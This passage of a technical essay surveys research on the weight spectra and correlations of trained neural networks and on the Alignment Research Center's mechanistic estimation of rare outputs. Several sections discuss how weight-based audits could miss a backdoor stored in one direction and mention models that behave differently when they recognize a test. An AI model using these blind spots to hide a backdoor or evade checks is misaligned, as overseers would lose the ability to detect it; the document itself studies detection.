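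Hu and colleagues treat layers with a large α as undertrained, while Zhang and colleagues describe them as overtrained. The two papers share authors, and the theory supports the first reading, so "overtrained" is probably a slip.

### Whether the tail is a power law

Thamm and colleagues tested the power law directly, first with Hill plots, which show the estimated exponent at each point along the tail. A true power law gives a flat stretch, but they found none in an MLP, a small convolutional network or AlexNet. In the last layer of VGG19, α was about 2 in the middle of the tail and about 3 among the largest values.

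They then computed a p-value for each of eight layers by fitting a power law, generating 2,500 artificial data sets from it and counting how many deviated from their own fits at least as much as the real data did. The test rejected the power law in five layers at the 5% level. A sixth passed narrowly, with p = 0.059, but a truncated power law described it significantly better, so the pure power law remained plausible for only two of the eight. Yet all eight had a fitted α between 2.07 and 3.02, so the exponents alone would not have revealed the poor fits.

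A truncated power law adds an exponential factor that thins out the largest values:

density ∝ λ^(−α) × e^(−cλ)

The local exponent of this curve is α + cλ. With α = 2 and c = 0.1, it rises from 2.1 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10, so the exponent from a plain power-law fit depends on which part of the tail is fitted.

A matrix can also have a low α without a power law. Adding 100 outliers, each with a singular value of 10, to the random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix lowers the upper-half α from 2.12 to 1.94, although the resulting matrix belongs in the third stage, bulk plus spikes.

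Thamm and colleagues conclude that α is only a "heuristic tool". Researchers on the other side of the debate have since partly conceded the point about the curve's shape. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) model the spectra of weight matrices with a truncated power law. A poor fit doesn't make α useless, since the slope of a straight line can be a helpful summary of a curved trend. But it does undercut the idea that α is a constant of the layer, independent of how one measures it.

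### Where heavy tails come from

The easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to fill a matrix with independent random numbers that are occasionally enormous. Martin and Mahoney used such matrices to model strongly correlated weights. Trained networks rarely have such extreme individual weights, so the heavy tail has to come from how the weights are arranged. Hodgkinson and colleagues propose three sources.

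One explanation for the heavy tails in trained weights is the training data. Images and text have covariance matrices with heavy-tailed spectra, and a network can inherit them. The data can't be the full explanation, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents.

Another is the temperature of training, τ. Hodgkinson and colleagues model training as a compromise that minimizes

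average loss + τ × (distance from the initial distribution)

As training goes on, τ falls and the network can move further from its random start.

The last source is structure in the singular vectors. These can point in any direction in a fully random matrix, but structure, such as a division into separate blocks, constrains them, and the singular values then repel one another less. A parameter κ measures this repulsion. An infinite κ gives the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the tail gets heavier as κ falls towards zero.

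The resulting curves match the spectra of a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes, with κ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 for the three heaviest tails. The researchers chose κ separately for each spectrum, so the match shows that the family of curves is flexible enough to fit these spectra, but not that structured singular vectors caused the tails. The derivation for weight matrices is also limited to a final layer fitted to fixed inputs.

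The gaps between singular values are evidence against taking the model literally. Its formula gives each pair of values a repulsion exponent of κ divided by the size of the matrix. For κ = 1.9 and a few hundred singular values, this is below 0.01, so neighbouring values would be nearly independent. Thamm and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.79 and 1.04 in their 22 trained matrices, where 1 is the value for a fully random matrix and 0 means independence. Hodgkinson and colleagues use their formula as an approximation to the overall spectrum, so it may still describe the tail well. They also write that it is premature to link their parameters to how well a model generalizes, so their theory does not explain the connection between α and quality.

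### Why the theory singles out 2

*SETOL* (semi-empirical theory of learning) tries to explain that connection. It starts from a standard model in statistical physics, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, and extends it from single neurons to whole weight matrices. It then derives a formula for a layer's "quality", or its contribution to accuracy on new data. The theory is semi-empirical because the formula takes the layer's measured spectrum as an input.

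The derivation uses one step of the renormalization group, a method physicists use to remove weakly correlated parts of a system while keeping their overall effect. That step gives a second condition for an ideal layer, separate from the power-law fit. Martin and his co-author Christopher Hinrichs report that the condition and the fit agree well in a small MLP and in large pretrained models. They interpret α = 2 as the boundary between generalizing and overfitting.

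Simple arithmetic shows what is special about 2. In an infinitely long power-law tail with α above 2, the largest fraction p of the values holds a share of the total energy equal to

p^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The top 1% of values hold about 5% of the tail's energy at α = 4, 10% at α = 3 and 66% at α = 2.1. The share approaches 100% as α approaches 2, so a layer with α near 2 relies heavily on a few directions. But because a real matrix is finite, nothing abrupt has to happen at α = 2. Experiments are needed to determine whether a layer with α below 2 has overfitted.

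### A late collapse in accuracy

Prakash and Martin ran such an experiment with the small MLP described earlier, whose accuracy on new images collapsed as outliers appeared in its shuffled weights. They trained it on only 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and started it from unusually large weights. This setup produces grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. They call the later collapse in accuracy anti-grokking.

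They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. The table gives averages for each phase. The MNIST figures come from a repeat run with somewhat smaller starting weights.

| | Before grokking | Grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| MNIST: mean α | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
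| MNIST: outliers per shuffled layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: mean α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition: outliers per shuffled layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Both networks kept much of what they had learned after the collapse. Their accuracy stayed above chance, which is 10% for digits and under 1% for this addition task, although the paper's abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance.

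In both tasks, α fell as the networks began to generalize. On MNIST it kept falling, to well below 2, but in the addition network it rose back to 3.9, close to its value before grokking. So α alone could not distinguish a network that had yet to generalize from one that had partly stopped generalizing. Prakash and Martin warn that the late values may be unreliable because the outliers distort the power-law fit.

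The MNIST result also fits poorly with treating α = 2 as a special value. The paper calls α an early warning, but reports that in the main run it averaged 2.9 when test accuracy peaked and fell below 2 just after the drop in accuracy. Shuffled-matrix outliers gave a better warning, since they appeared at the start of the collapse in both tasks. They do not measure its severity, though, because a run with weight decay also ended with two outliers in one layer and one in another, yet lost only a little accuracy.

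Very large individual weights probably explain part of the low α. In the collapsed MNIST network, one weight in the first layer was −14.8. The bulk of that layer's initial spectrum ended near 7, so this weight alone was enough to create a large outlier. During grokking, by contrast, α fell while the shuffled matrices had no outliers, which suggests that the earlier fall came from correlations between weights.

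Prakash and Martin compared their measures with four others. Activation sparsity, the share of inactive neurons, rose steadily through both the improvement and the collapse. Local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are deleted, stayed flat until late in the collapse. The entropy of the weights gave no clear signal. The overall size of the weights rose in the repeat run, from 16.8 to 27.6 on average, but in networks without weight decay it can also rise while accuracy improves. A held-out test set would have revealed the collapse more directly than any of these measures, so the measures that need no data are useful mainly to someone who has a model's weights but no suitable test data.

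### What alpha can tell a safety analyst

Outside auditors are often in that position. Computing α takes little compute, and the result doesn't change when all the weights in a layer grow or shrink together. Auditors can use unusual values to decide which layers to examine first, or as a sign that something went wrong in training. Prakash and Martin found an unusually large number of layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that this may harm the models in unpredictable ways, but they did not test for this, and they acknowledge that some very well-trained models have layers with α far from 2.

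Predictions of a model's abilities also call for caution. Zhang and colleagues collected up to 499 language models and predicted each one's benchmark scores from the scores of the models whose pattern of α across layers was most like its own. Models descended from the same base have similar patterns and often similar scores, so the method could work largely by matching models that share a base.

The main limitation of α for safety analysis is that it is one number per layer, calculated only from singular values. Replacing all of a matrix's singular vectors with random ones would leave α unchanged but erase what the layer had learned. Two layers with the same α can also produce entirely different behaviour. In the MNIST network, the evidence of what had gone wrong came from a singular vector, the first layer's strongest input direction. Displayed as an image, it was a smooth ring at peak accuracy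 and looked like a figure 8 after the collapse, which suggests that the network had memorized particular digits.

α is also insensitive to small changes in the weights. Adding one outlier with a singular value of 10 to a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix lowers the upper-half α by only about 0.002, though the outlier is five times as large as the edge of the bulk. Because α averages over many singular values, it would not reveal a backdoor stored in a single direction. Fine-tuning is just as hard to detect with α. Zhang and colleagues found an α of about 2.85 for both Llama-3.1 and the fine-tuned Tulu-3, which have nearly identical spectra.

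## Correlations between neurons and between layers

Replacing the singular vectors in U and V of a trained matrix W = USVᵀ with random ones, while keeping the singular values S, would destroy the learned function but leave every measurement based on the spectrum unchanged, including outlier counts and α. The earlier 2-by-2 example, with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), turns the direction (0.6, 0.8) into (10, 0). The matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 5) has the same singular values but turns that direction into (6, 4). In a network, the new layer would respond to the wrong inputs and send its outputs in directions the next layer can't use. Much of what a network learns must therefore lie in its singular vectors and in how well each layer's output directions match the inputs the next layer responds to.

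### Separating the singular values from the singular vectors

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, trained a six-layer MLP on MNIST with each weight matrix stored as the three factors of its singular value decomposition and every singular value starting at 1. Training only the singular values gave 37% accuracy on new images. Training only the output directions U gave 93%, training only the input directions V gave 95%, and training all three factors gave 97.5%. So a network can learn this task without changing its singular values. Comparing the 37% with the other results is less fair, because the network has only 2,570 singular values to adjust, while the output directions of a single 512 × 512 matrix can rotate in 130,816 independent ways.

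He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment close to the thought experiment on a real language model. They took a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fine-tuned to follow instructions and replaced the output directions of its attention matrices with those of the base model, leaving the singular values and input directions unchanged. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 85.1% to 0%. It recovered to 84.5% when they rotated the base model's output directions the same way fine-tuning had rotated the input directions.

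The collapse is partly an artefact of arbitrary signs. A singular value decomposition determines each pair of singular vectors only up to a shared sign, so software may flip a pair in one model and not in the other. Combining vectors from the two models then reverses some directions, even if fine-tuning barely changed them. The repair also corrects these signs. The experiment shows that a matrix depends on the right pairing of inputs with outputs, but it does not show that fine-tuning stored its results in that pairing.

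The singular values also matter. He and Cao replaced the fine-tuned model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant, and it still solved 85.6% of the maths problems. It solved none with the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of the same design trained on different data.

Even the spectrum of the weight change can look random. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that in some small trained networks, it took 50–52% of the singular values of each matrix's change to cover 90% of its energy, and 77–80% to cover 99%. For a random square matrix, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives 51% and 77%. Yet the networks had learned their tasks, and recovering their performance took 80 to 100 or more singular directions per matrix.

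### Two random matrices that are not interchangeable

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained 100 ordinary copies of their MLP, which averaged 96.8% accuracy. They then replaced one layer at a time with either the layer's own starting weights or a fresh draw from the same distribution. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Layer replaced | Own starting weights | Fresh random weights |
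|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

With fresh random weights, the network performed at chance in every case. The fresh weights and the original starting weights are random matrices from the same distribution, so no test of the matrix alone could distinguish them, and α had almost the same distribution for both. As with the frozen layers described earlier, the rest of the network had come to depend on those particular starting weights.

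The effect is weaker in some larger models. In GPT-2, replacing a layer's weights with fresh random ones often barely changed performance. Skip connections in transformers pass the main vector around each layer as well as through it, so the rest of the network can still work when one layer adds only noise.

### Covariance among the weights of a layer

The covariance of a layer's weights is one way to measure structure that the spectrum misses. It treats each neuron's list of weights as one sample from a distribution. For a layer with m neurons,

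C = WᵀW / m

The entry in row i and column j of C is the product of a neuron's weights on inputs i and j, averaged over neurons without subtracting the mean. If the weights are independent, the off-diagonal entries are close to zero. If neurons with a large positive weight on one input also tend to have one on another, the entry for that pair is positive.

The eigenvectors of C are the input directions V, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by m. C therefore depends on S and V but not U. WWᵀ depends on S and U, and shows which neurons have similar weights.

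These directions can reflect the kind of task a network learned. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compared image classifiers whose spatial filters were frozen, so training changed only how they combined channels. Networks trained on different photograph collections had similar leading eigenvectors in many layers. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, also resembled one another, but their eigenvectors were very different from those of networks trained on true labels.

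### Products of adjacent matrices

Some structure is invisible in either of two matrices and obvious in their product. If x and y are the vectors of two tokens, the attention score between them is, before scaling,

score = xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ y

where W_Q and W_K are one head's query and key matrices, written with one row per input dimension. (Many recent models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text.) Suppose the head has 64 dimensions and both matrices are random with entry variance 1/64. If they are independent, every entry of the product is typically about 0.125 in size. If they are the same random matrix, the diagonal entries are close to 1 and the rest are still about 0.125. The head then gives high scores to pairs of similar tokens. Yet each matrix on its own is perfectly random and would pass every test in the earlier sections.

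Training produces different patterns in the query-key product depending on the task. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) shows that each pair of tokens contributes a rank-one matrix to the product's update. A model such as BERT, which fills in missing words using context from both sides, uses each token of a pair to predict the other, so the contributions are roughly symmetric. A model that predicts the next token uses only earlier tokens as context, which leads to a few columns with unusually large entries. Both patterns appeared across many trained models, and neither was present at initialization. Encoders like BERT also trained faster and reached higher accuracy when their query-key products started out symmetric.

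There is less evidence of alignment between whole layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that soon after training began, the strongest output directions of one layer aligned weakly with the strongest input directions of the next, but this alignment later faded. Alignment was clearer between query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured the overlap between the 64 strongest output directions of one transformer block and the 64 strongest input directions of the next. In a Llama model the overlap was 0.019, or 1.2 times the random baseline. These results are compatible with the replacement experiment, where layers depended heavily on one another, because they cover only the strongest directions of neighbouring layers, and a transformer block can also use the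 output of much earlier blocks.

### Mimetic initialization

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, looked at these products in a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. In a model trained on ImageNet, the query-key product often had a clearly positive diagonal, while the product of the value and attention-output matrices tended to have a negative one. They then built these patterns into fresh weights:

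1. Choose a target for each product. For images they used 0.7Z + 0.7I for query-key and 0.4Z − 0.4I for value-output, where I is the identity matrix and Z is random with entry variance 1/d for vectors of width d.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the target, USVᵀ.
3. Split it into two factors. The query matrix becomes U√S and the key matrix becomes V√S, keeping only as many directions as the head has dimensions. The value-output target is split in a similar way, at full rank.
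4. Train the network as usual.

After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 90.8% in the standard small model, and from 86.4% to 92.3% in a model twice as wide with twelve heads. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 4.1 points with one training recipe but only 0.6 points with a longer one designed for vision transformers.

The two formulas worked about as well as trained weights. A six-head model reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the formulas and 91.2% with attention weights and position vectors copied from an ImageNet model. Copying only one of the two patterns gave 87.2% or 89.2% (the paper's table and text disagree about which is which). Reversing the sign of the value-output diagonal gave 89.7%. Replacing the regular position vectors, which mark where each patch sits in the image, with random ones lowered accuracy to 88.7%. This fits Trockman and Kolter's explanation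 that the positive query-key diagonal makes each patch attend mostly to itself and its neighbours.

A network initialized this way still has to learn every image class, because its initial weights depart from independent random numbers in a way that helps learning but contains no information about cats or lorries. Some of the structure in a trained network could likewise be generic and reveal nothing about what that particular network has learned.

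The pattern is less clear in language models. In GPT-2, the diagonals often had the opposite signs from those in vision models. Trockman and Kolter still used the vision-model signs, with smaller constants, and lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 28.9 to 28.2. Imitating GPT-2's positive value-output diagonal brought no improvement.

### Patterns across many networks

One trained network gives only one value for each weight, so it can't show whether two particular weights tend to vary together. Trockman and Kolter (2026), in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, therefore trained about 10,000 tiny image classifiers, each with at most about 10,000 weights, from different random starts. They then computed the covariance between every pair of weights in the two matrices of an MLP block.

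If the weights were independent, this covariance matrix would be zero away from its diagonal. Instead it had stripes, most clearly for the first matrix, which suggests that weights in the same row or column shift up or down together. To imitate this, Trockman and Kolter added one small constant to every weight in the first matrix of each block. This clearly improved accuracy after 10 or 20 passes through CIFAR-10, but in convolutional networks the advantage had mostly disappeared after 50. A 22-million-weight vision transformer ended at 68.8% accuracy on ImageNet with the added constant and 68.4% without it.

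In the vision transformers, weights in the first matrix also tended to have the opposite sign to their counterparts in the second. Copying that pattern did not help, so a consistent departure from randomness isn't necessarily useful at the start of training.

*Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) also studied populations of networks. After training, a Gaussian model with independent weights no longer described them well, and a more general Gaussian model with correlated weights was a better candidate. In networks initialised with Gaussian weights, the correlation between summary statistics of the first two layers rose from 0.41 to 0.97.

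*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports shared low-dimensional structure in much larger collections, including about 500 vision transformers and 500 small fine-tuning add-ons for Mistral-7B. The add-ons all modify the same base model, which may explain part of the structure they share.

### The rainbow model

If covariances capture most of what a network has learned, it should be possible to throw away the trained weights, draw new ones with the same covariances, and get a working network. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, tried this:

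1. Compute the covariance C of each layer's weights in a trained network.
2. Draw a new first layer, W = G√C, where G is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers and √C is the matrix square root of C.
3. Run the training images through the new layer and the original one, and find the rotation that best maps the new outputs onto the old ones.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance to match, draw that layer, and repeat up to the last layer.
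5. Rotate the final classifier in the same way, or retrain it.

The rotation is necessary because the new layer has different neurons, so its outputs contain nearly the same information as before but in different coordinates. Guth and colleagues prove that all sufficiently wide networks drawn from this model compute nearly the same function.

Guth and colleagues tested it on a scattering network, an image classifier with fixed spatial filters that learns only how to combine channels. The trained network had seven hidden layers and scored 92% on CIFAR-10. At the largest width, the resampled network scored 85%, or 89% with a retrained classifier. Most comparable methods without learned features score below 83%, although Guth and colleagues cite one that reaches 90%. So the learned covariances were enough to recover most of the accuracy, but a high score on CIFAR-10 doesn't prove that a network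 needs them.

The covariances also explain most of the outliers. In the sixth layer, more than 25% of the squared singular values could lie outside the Marchenko–Pastur range. After the researchers multiplied the weights by the inverse of √C, only 8% did, and in the second and fourth layers only 2% and 4% did. This is a real test because they averaged the covariance over 50 networks, whereas dividing a matrix by its own covariance would remove every outlier automatically.

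What remained after that division was largely the random initialization. Training mostly stretched the starting weights along a few directions and kept the neurons' relative positions along each one. To a good approximation, the trained layer was

W ≈ W₀√C

where W₀ is the starting matrix, scaled to unit variance. In a smaller network with 128 channels, about 30 directions were enough to keep the accuracy.

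If a network passes this test, its average accuracy does not depend on any property of individual neurons beyond their joint covariance, but rare behaviour still could. Suppose one neuron out of 400 has a weight of 10 along a backdoor's trigger direction and the others have none. The covariance along that direction is 100/400 = 0.25, so each neuron in the resampled layer would have a weight of about 0.5 there, with a random sign. The sum of squared weights would stay about the same, but no single neuron would respond strongly to the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images might not change at all.

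Poor performance by a resampled network is harder to interpret than good performance, because the weights may not be Gaussian, for example if some neurons have specialized, or the covariance estimates may be poor. Guth and colleagues found that resampled networks performed worse as width decreased, and that the Gaussian model was inadequate for ImageNet at practical widths. They also expect it to fail for ordinary convolutional networks, whose learned spatial filters respond to particular orientations and frequencies that a single Gaussian can't reproduce. These results are for image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about language models.

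### Four random controls

The experiments in this section use increasingly demanding random controls. The table orders them by how much of the trained network they keep.

| Control | What it keeps | What it randomizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent entries | Shape and overall variance | Everything else |
| Matched spectrum | Singular values | Input and output directions |
| Matched covariance | Singular values and input directions | Output directions |
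| Matched covariance with layer alignment | The above, and the fit between layers | Individual neurons |

The fresh and shuffled matrices described earlier belong in the first row. Shihab and colleagues used a control from the second row, applied to the change in the matrix, when they deleted the strongest 1% of directions. The third row preserves what a layer responds to, but if every layer were redrawn this way, each would receive inputs in coordinates that don't match its weights. The rainbow model adds rotations that correct this mismatch.

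How far a network is from random depends on the control. The sixth layer of the scattering network has many outliers compared with a random matrix with independent entries, but far fewer compared with one with matched covariances. When the control also matches alignment, the whole network differs from a random one by 7 points of accuracy. The choice matters even among controls with independent entries. Replacing the third layer of the MNIST network with a fresh random matrix lowers accuracy by 86.6 points, but returning it to the random matrix it started from lowers accuracy by only 1.9.

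The weaker controls are suitable for testing whether training changed a matrix at all. The stronger ones can show whether a finding goes beyond structure the analyst already knows about, but they contain learned information themselves. A network that matches its rainbow model has still learned something, and its covariances compactly describe much of what it learned. They could also serve as advice for methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights.

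A covariance control can also make the range of singular values too wide when the covariance is estimated from only one network. For example, suppose a large square random matrix has singular values up to 2 and covariance C. If a new matrix is drawn as G√C, where G is a fresh random matrix, its singular values extend to about 2.6, because C already contains the random variation of the first matrix and G adds more. Keeping S and V from the singular value decomposition USVᵀ and randomizing only U avoids this problem.

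## Estimating behaviour from weights, before and after training

An AI model can behave well on every input its developers try and still do serious harm on one input in a billion. Random sampling would take about a billion inputs to find that failure once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, wants to calculate the failure rate from the model's weights instead. Its current methods rely on the weights being random, so they are the clearest example of a safety tool that could stop working once a model is trained.

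ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to measure the three separate probabilities, but it would take about 10¹⁸ to observe a catastrophe. The method depends on an accurate account of the structure, because if the conditions had a common cause, the probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

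ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from how the network computes and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition, but its examples make the idea fairly clear. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put its average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator that had predicted an average of 0 from the network's structure would correct its prediction only for those 100 inputs and return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. One would want this result for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, though it looks perverse for an ordinary program. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator would need that explanation to predict an average of 1.

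### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε, and meets three requirements:

1. It takes no longer than running the network on about 1/ε² inputs.
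2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what the average of 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
3. It is mechanistic.

The problem as stated allows the explanation to simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a "context" and the rest, and the estimator has to give the average output for a randomly chosen context. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, so it can't contain the answer for every context.

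The argument for the principle is that any consistent surprise must have a source. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a naive calculation gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The source might be that parts of the circuit share inputs and are therefore correlated, which an explanation could point out. Or it might be that only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to name those ten bits, because the estimator can check every combination. This is an intuition, not a proof, but ARC has found estimators that fit the principle for several random problems, including the volume left when random planes cut up a high-dimensional space.

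An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would be of little use for rare catastrophes. Suppose a failure has probability 10⁻⁶ and the estimator has as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take. The principle then allows a typical error of √(10⁻⁶/10,000) = 10⁻⁵, ten times the probability itself. The safety application therefore depends on the estimator doing much better than sampling on trained networks. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do so, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit.

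### Cumulant propagation, one layer at a time

ARC's method for random networks, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the input distribution from layer to layer instead of running inputs through the network. The summary consists of cumulants: the mean of each neuron, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian. The user chooses the highest order K to track. With K = 2, the method is also called covariance propagation.

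Take two independent inputs, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and two neurons with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0).

1. Multiply by the weights. Both neurons have mean 0 before the nonlinearity. Their variances are 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 1, and their covariance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.
2. Find the means after the ReLU. For a standard Gaussian, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399.
3. Find the variances. The average of ReLU(z)² is 0.5, so each variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
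4. Find the covariance. The ReLU has slope 1 half the time and slope 0 otherwise, so its average slope is 0.5. The covariance is therefore about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.

The first three steps are exact here, but the fourth is an approximation. For two standard Gaussian neurons with covariance c, the covariance after the ReLU is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

and the method keeps only the first term. With c = 0.6, the true value is 0.180, so 0.15 is about 16% too low. With c = 0.06, the approximation is only 2% too low. In a random layer with n neurons, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.06 at a width of 256. The approximation is good because random weights keep these off-diagonal covariances small, and it improves with width.

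A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is 1 in this example and doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The first term alone would give 0.25 instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately, and when K is odd they also track one extra total from the next order up. When they removed these two refinements, the error stopped falling as width increased.

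The next layer adds another approximation, which is to treat each neuron's input as Gaussian. Suppose a neuron adds the two ReLU outputs. Its input has mean 0.798 and estimated variance 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.982, and a Gaussian with those values would average 0.916 after the ReLU. But the sum of two non-negative numbers is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the true average is 0.798. In a wide random network, a neuron adds hundreds of small positive and negative contributions, so its input is much closer to Gaussian. Tracking third- and fourth-order cumulants corrects much of the remaining error.

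The computation required rises steeply with K. At a width of 256, a layer has 65,536 second-order cumulants and 16.8 million third-order ones. Wu and colleagues reduce the computation with a factorized version, which stores the large cumulant tables as products of smaller ones and gives the same answer.

### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues proved in May 2026 that the factorized method is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the width of the network, when both must reach the same small error. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/nᴷ, and for K = 3 the factorized method takes about n³ operations per layer. Suppose the squared error must be slightly below 1/n², so that K = 2 is not quite enough. Sampling would need about n² runs at n² operations per layer each, or n⁴ per layer in total, compared with n³ for the factorized method. The advantage can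 be larger at other accuracies.

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian weights and polynomial nonlinearities, though Wu and colleagues believe it extends to other nonlinearities, such as the ReLU. It bounds the error only on average over random networks, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. This limitation is important if training or an attacker has selected the weights.

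Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with a width of 256 and checked the estimates against about 17 billion samples per network. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorized versions had roughly 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results were similar for GELU and tanh networks. But sampling often did better when the methods were compared by actual running time, because Wu and colleagues had not optimized their code for the hardware.

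The trouble with depth is that errors and correlations build up. AIcrowd's *problem setup*, written for a contest on this task, explains that neurons are nearly independent in shallow layers but become correlated as the signal passes through more weight matrices. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, measured relative to the output's variance, grows in proportion to

(L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight, whereas sampling gets no less accurate with depth. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

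Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a step that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. Estimating probabilities too small to sample is called low probability estimation. The method used about as much compute as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1/5,695, or about 0.00018. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than this threshold, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the threshold.

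These rare events are easier to estimate than the ones that matter for safety. In a wide random network, the input to the last step is close to Gaussian, so values above 3 lie in the tail of a smooth, well-understood distribution. A backdoor, by contrast, makes a few inputs cause a large response that can't be predicted from the network's responses to ordinary inputs.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also replace sampled data in training. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale with "mechanistic distillation", in which a student network of width 8 learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16. At each step, they calculated the average difference between the two networks from their weights and adjusted the student to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with sampled inputs. One explanation they suggest is that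 the student stops being random as it learns, and the method has good guarantees only for random networks.

### What training breaks

Strong correlations between neurons are a problem in trained networks, where many pairs respond to the same feature. A partial remedy is to calculate the covariances after the nonlinearity exactly, instead of keeping only the first term, as Kuang and Lin (2026) do according to Wu and colleagues. The improvement is negligible in wide random networks, where the covariances are small, but it could matter much more after training.

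A harder problem is structure that covariances don't capture at all. Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first two are independent, and the third is always the product of the first two. Any two of the three are independent, so the covariance matrix is the same as for three independent outputs. A later neuron computes ReLU(sum − 2), which is 1 if all three outputs are +1 and 0 otherwise.

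| Third sign | Chance that all three are +1 | True average of ReLU(sum − 2) | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the others | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Product of the other two | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.107 |
| Opposite of the product | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |

Covariance propagation treats the sum as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3, so it gives the same probability in all three cases. That probability is fairly close to the true value if the signs are independent, less than half the true value in the second case, and positive in the third, where the event cannot happen.

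Third-order cumulants would distinguish these cases, because the cumulant linking all three signs is 0, 1 or −1. But training could also produce ten signs in which any nine are independent and the tenth is the product of the others. All cumulants linking fewer than ten different neurons would then be zero. A full table of tenth-order cumulants for a layer of 256 neurons would have 256¹⁰ entries, or about 10²⁴, though someone who already knew which ten neurons to look at would need only one of them.

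In a wide random network, such coincidences are rare and have small effects, so dropping the higher orders is safe. But gradient descent keeps any combination of neurons that lowers the loss, whatever its order. It also makes the layers depend on one another, as the replacement experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues showed. So even the part of a trained network that still looks random lacks the independence that the proof requires.

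### Advice

ARC's proposed fix is to give the estimator extra information, called advice, about the learned structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction, with the method for random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice after every training step, so that the estimator always has a current list of the higher-order terms to track.

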